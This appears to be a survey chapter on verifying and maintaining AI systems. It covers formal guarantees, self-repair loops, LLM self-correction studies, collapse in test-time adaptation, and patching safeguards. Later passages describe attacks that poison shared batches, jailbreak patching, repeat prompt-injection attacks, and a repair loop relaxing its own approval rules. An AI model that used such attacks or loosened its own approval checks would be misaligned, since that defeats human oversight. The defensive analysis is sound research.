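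### The case for guaranteed safe AI

CaMeL's guarantees are possible because its designers know exactly how its interpreter works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems that act in the physical world. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of failure is below a stated limit.

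The shield for a braking car is a small example. Its world model is the physics of braking, its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and its proof is the calculation of the stopping distance.

Supporters argue that no amount of testing can rule out rare failures in a system that may face situations its testers never imagined. They also argue that, although large networks are difficult to verify, a verifier doesn't need to analyse the network if it can check each plan or program the network produces before anyone uses it.

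The world model can also be inexact. The car's model could assume only that braking slows it by between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. A proof would then cover wet roads too, although the car would always have to start braking twice as far ahead.

### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the world only as far as the underlying model of the world is accurate. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it. Dickson also doubts that advanced AI will solve these problems before it creates the dangers the proofs are meant to prevent.

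Rounding caused false certificates in Lipschitz networks, which illustrates the first objection on a small scale. If engineers can get their own computer's arithmetic wrong, a model of a city or an immune system will contain far larger errors.

A cautious world model helps, but one that covered everything that might happen in a human body would allow so many outcomes that the verifier could prove almost no useful action safe. Small modelling errors also become more dangerous when the AI system is capable. If it generates many plans and keeps those that pass the check, it will tend to keep plans that pass only because of mistakes in the model, much as an adaptive attack finds the inputs on which a defence fails.

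These objections are strong against guarantees about pandemics or politics, but much weaker for software, chips and some industrial controls, where engineers designed the system and can describe most of it precisely. The proposal seems feasible there, and CaMeL is a modest step toward it.

### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was an obstacle even to verifying software. Engineers spent about 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, including OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, so the labour required should fall sharply.

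Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because checking the proof is a separate and much simpler job. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives an example of such a check. Suppose an untrusted program returns C as the product of two large matrices of zeros and ones, A and B, with arithmetic modulo 2. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes at most half the time, and so passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. This bound holds for every wrong answer, even one chosen to fool the checker, whereas a language model acting as judge offers no such assurance.

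Even an AI that is better at writing proofs can't prove a false statement, so it can't certify a classifier as robust around an input that has an adversarial example nearby. If its cryptographic assumption holds, the theorem on undetectable backdoors limits AI provers as much as any other verifier.

People still have to make sure the specification says what they want. Suppose an engineer asks for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does in seconds. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. An AI can suggest that missing condition, but no proof checker can confirm that a formal statement captures what its author meant. Nor can it confirm that a world model matches the real world, because facts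 such as whether a road is wet have to be measured.

AI-written proofs therefore remove much of the obstacle to verifying systems like CaMeL. Engineers can state precisely that an agent must never send a file to someone who isn't allowed to read it, and proving that an interpreter enforces this rule is ordinary software verification. But they still have no formal statement of "never help anyone make a weapon" to give the prover.

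## Monitoring, diagnosing and updating models in service

Most models in service have no proof of good behaviour, so their operators have to notice failures and correct them. Researchers have tried to automate this work with methods ranging from retraining a model on cleaned data to having a language model reread its own answer. Any correction can also break something that worked.

### Restarting software and correcting a model

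Much of what engineers call self-healing repairs the software around a model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a loop with eight stages: detect a problem, assess its urgency, diagnose it, plan a fix, get approval, carry out the fix, check that the system has recovered, and record the episode. Fixed rules handle known failures, and language-model agents handle failures whose diagnosis depends on context. At the approval stage, a policy determines whether a person must confirm the fix.

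When the server that runs a fraud detector crashes, the failure is obvious. A restart restores the last working state, and one test request confirms that the service is back. But if the detector starts approving fraudulent payments because criminals have changed their methods, the server reports no fault, and a restart loads the same weights, which make the same mistakes.

Some systems that supervise AI agents also repair ordinary software faults. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) presents a program that watches another agent and proposes changes to its code and prompts. In a case study, an agent's reminders were running late. The program traced the delay to notifications that didn't wait for the server's confirmation, and proposed a small piece of code and a new prompt to make them wait. A delay is easy to measure, so the program didn't have to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

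### Diagnosing why a model got worse

Rauba and colleagues designed their loop of monitoring, diagnosis, change and testing for models that have become less accurate. The diagnosis step assigns probabilities to possible causes, and a policy uses those probabilities to propose changes.

In one example, a model that predicts diabetes starts to perform worse. The system assigns a 95% probability to bad data as the cause, 3% to a change in how the inputs relate to the disease, and 2% to overfitting. It then compares two fixes. One deletes impossible records, such as patients aged over 200, and retrains the model. The other adds terms for interactions between the inputs. The first fix performs better on new data, so the system adopts it.

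Under one definition, the best diagnosis is the one whose fixes lead to the lowest expected error. If a diagnosis assigns probabilities to possible causes, and the system samples one cause and then picks a fix for it, the best diagnosis puts all its probability on a single cause. A confident diagnosis isn't necessarily a good one, though, since a system can be certain of the wrong cause. The definition also counts a false diagnosis as good if it happens to lead to a good fix.

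H-LLM, the working version, uses GPT-4 for diagnosis. A standard statistical test monitors the model's error rate. When the test signals a change, a program summarises each column of the data before and after it, along with the model's accuracy on different slices of the data. From these summaries, GPT-4 suggests possible causes, each with evidence and a confidence score. In one output, it flagged a negative minimum insulin value, which is impossible, and gave data-entry errors a confidence of 10 out of 10. GPT-4 then proposes fixes, such as removing suspect records or training separate models for some groups. The whole process takes 20 to 40 seconds.

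The main experiment used simulated patients with eight measurements each. Partway through, the simulation changed how the measurements related to diabetes and corrupted some values. The table gives the deployed model's accuracy when the corruption affected three of the eight measurements.

| Response to the change | 1% of values corrupted | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 43% | 44% | 46% |
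| Keep retraining on the most recent batches | 74% | 70% | 62% |
| Train a new model after an alarm | 77% | 69% | 61% |
| Add a new model to a weighted group of old ones | 77% | 69% | 61% |
| H-LLM | 95% | 90% | 70% |

A second experiment used five existing datasets but again simulated the corruption, by multiplying some test values by a constant. H-LLM restored the original values before the model made its predictions. In one setting, accuracy was 70% on a poker dataset, compared with 49% for the best alternative, and 56% on airline data, compared with 54%.

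These settings suit H-LLM. Multiplying values by a constant produces ages and insulin levels that stand out in the summaries GPT-4 receives. In the main experiment, the best fix was always to remove corrupted data, and none of the four alternatives did that before training. A simple filter for implausible numbers might therefore achieve much of the same gain. Rauba and colleagues found that diagnosis was less accurate when corruption was milder. Adversarial examples would be even harder to detect this way, because shifting each pixel by a few brightness steps barely changes a dataset's averages and ranges.

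H-LLM tests its fixes on the data that arrives between the change and the alarm, so it also needs correct labels for that data. In weather forecasting these labels arrive the next day, but a hospital predicting diabetes may wait years to learn whether a patient develops it.

Where labels are available, the test limits the damage from false alarms because H-LLM changes the model only if the change beats leaving it alone. In the simulation, a more sensitive monitor therefore led to higher accuracy, whereas a system that retrains after every alarm can make a model that was working well worse.

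### When a repair loop does harm

An invented example shows how much false alarms can matter. Suppose a loop catches 90% of faults and repairs 80% of those it catches. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy cases, and the unnecessary repairs break 2% of those cases. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, first with 100 faults and then with 10.

| | 100 faults at the start | 10 faults at the start |
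|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90 | 9 |
| Faults repaired | 72 | 7.2 |
| Original faults left | 28 | 2.8 |
| False alarms | 495 | 499.5 |
| Healthy cases broken | 9.9 | 10 |
| Total faults at the end | about 38 | about 13 |

The loop removes most of the faults in the first service but increases their number in the second. At a rate of about 14 faults in 10,000 cases, it adds as many faults as it removes, and below that rate the operator would do better to switch it off.

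Better detection wouldn't be enough to fix the second service. Even if the loop caught all ten faults, it would repair only eight and break ten healthy cases, leaving 12 faulty cases. Testing repairs before they take effect would help far more. If the tests blocked nine in ten harmful repairs and no good ones, the total would fall to about four.

### Language models that revise their own answers

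The same arithmetic applies when a language model rereads its answer and decides whether to change it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But it had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it gained 122 and lost 159.

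Early studies mostly found that self-correction lowered accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers without outside feedback. On 200 school maths problems, two rounds of review lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%. On commonsense questions, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Some earlier papers had reported gains because their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one.

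Huang and colleagues also compared self-correction with other ways of using the same amount of computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, they answered 83.0% of the maths problems correctly, using nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine separate answers was correct on 88.2%.

One explanation was that models could fix mistakes but not find them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could correct errors when told where they were. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no cases of prompted models successfully correcting themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

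*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of those in its own answer.

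Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank this gap by 89.3%. Tsui traces the gap to training data. Typical examples for ordinary chatbots contain no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while those for reasoning models contain dozens. *Cross-Context Review* proposes a related remedy, having the model review its work in a new session as if someone else had written it.

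However, planted mistakes were much easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, and changing the prompt would not supply it.

Training has produced larger improvements. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded a model for good second attempts. On a set of competition maths problems, the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, and its second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to check their own solutions. These models then solved new problems about as well as models trained to write solutions, and sometimes better.

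*DeepSeekMath-V2* is a much stronger example. Before special training, a model asked to write and then assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. They added a second check to penalise the verifier for inventing flaws, then rewarded the proof-writing model for both good proofs and accurate assessments of them.

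For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The model received no outside feedback while solving the problems, but it had learned to find errors partly from the mathematicians' scores.

Self-correction works best where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. On logic puzzles, where a model can check a solution clause by clause, a second pass removed an average of 66% of the errors and almost never spoiled a right answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and spoiled 13.25%.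 The strongest models gained less on such tasks, perhaps because they already check their reasoning before they answer.

Zhang found a similar mixture in 29 open models, with revision lowering accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. One possible remedy is a gate, a small program that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for another model, on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

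These studies measured errors that models made without being attacked. A prompt that misleads a model on the first pass is still in its input on the second and can mislead it again, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

### Models that update themselves on incoming data

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without labels and one batch of inputs at a time. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its spread. If fog makes every photograph paler, the averages from training no longer match the inputs, and the simplest form of adaptation recalculates them from the current batch. Tent, an influential method, also adjusts some of the weights in these layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

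A model's confidence in its predictions is a poor substitute for labels when updating the model. When the model is confidently wrong, the update strengthens the error, and later updates build on it. The easiest way for a model to be confident about every image is to assign them all the same class, and a model that adapts for long enough can come close to doing this.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RDumb* with streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photographs, in which one kind of simulated disturbance slowly gives way to another. They say a method has collapsed if it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard network.

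| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA, which keeps weights near their original values | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which restores the original weights every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

In the RDumb paper's tests, EATA was the only earlier weight-updating method that avoided collapse, and it too performed worse than the unadapted model with a vision transformer. RDumb performed best by regularly resetting the model to its original weights.

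Newer methods still collapse. In Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, PALM, a 2025 method, scored 0.13% on the hard stream, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. EATA scored 0.8% in the same tests, compared with the 8.7% that Press and colleagues measured, so results also depend heavily on the set-up.

One method for resetting adapted models tracks how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the method restores some of the original weights, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. On a hard stream of images, adding it to the best existing method raised accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets at fixed intervals and 1.3% for an unadapted model. The gain is large, but the adapted model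 still misclassified nearly four images in five.

Short tests can miss collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found none in three methods over 256 batches of small photographs. Tent even improved, from 74.4% to 76.4%, when one kind of noise recurred. But Press and colleagues used streams more than 400 times as long.

### Poisoned updates

Adaptation also lets one user's inputs affect another user's results. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in all 20 images of a batch. The layer subtracts the batch average and passes on 0 for each image. If an attacker submits one of the images with a value of 41 instead, the average rises to 3, and the other 19 images get −2 before rescaling, even though they are unchanged.

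*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used projected gradient descent to search for the most damaging images of this kind. On a set of corrupted ImageNet images, an attacker who controlled 5% of a batch could make the model assign a chosen wrong class to someone else's image, which the attacker had not altered, more than 92% of the time. The attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch, which would usually require an insider. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studied attacks under more realistic conditions, in which poisoned images harm the predictions for later users.

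An ordinary certificate does not protect against this attack, because the attacker changes the model, not the victim's input. A certifier would have to bound the effect of every batch the attacker could submit and of every update that followed.

Some defences make the averages harder to move. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the mean with the median, which would remain 1 in the example above. It also found that earlier defences against poisoned batches had limited effect. Wu and colleagues had suggested starting from an adversarially trained model and mixing in the averages from training, which limits the attacker's influence but also how far the model can adapt.

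### Patching safeguards after an attack

Chatbot developers usually repair safeguards in a more controlled way, by collecting examples of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and then updating the filters or the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that this process keeps the risk low. Its plan includes patching every 24 hours.

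That schedule makes testing difficult. Someone misusing the model may need only a few answers a day, because the rest of their work happens away from the computer, but a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on everything could use it for hundreds of prepared requests before the next patch. The plan therefore also calls for patching whenever a tester has obtained as many harmful answers as a real attacker could use in a day. This is only a proposal, and even if the patches work perfectly, an attacker who needs just one answer can get it before the first patch.

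*Rapid Response* (2024) measured how well such patches work. Using a single example of each type of jailbreak, retraining a filter or writing text patterns for it to match cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. The patches were usually less effective against new variants of the same jailbreaks, and they generally made the system refuse more harmless requests, like the false alarms in the invented example. Where nearly all users are harmless, even a small rise in the refusal rate can affect more people than the patch protects.

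*What Victims Take Away* (2026) followed players who attacked one another's defences against prompt injection. After a successful attack, the same family of attacks succeeded against the victim 52% of the time until the victim changed the defence, and 22% of the time afterwards. Against other players, these attacks succeeded about 25% of the time both before and after the change. Patching thus returned the victim to roughly average protection but still left it vulnerable. The comparison is loose because the attacks before and after the change came from partly different incidents.

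Patches to ordinary software can fail even more often when the attacker adapts. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired programs with unpublished security flaws. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, though the rounds were part of continuing contests and so weren't independent trials. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it, so rerunning the old attack is too weak a test of a repair.

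Programs can already retrain a filter, replay known attacks and restore an earlier version if a patch fails. People still have to decide which answers are harmful, how many harmless requests the system may refuse, and which patches can go out without a person's approval. If an automatic loop could relax its own approval rules, nobody would be left to stop a bad repair.
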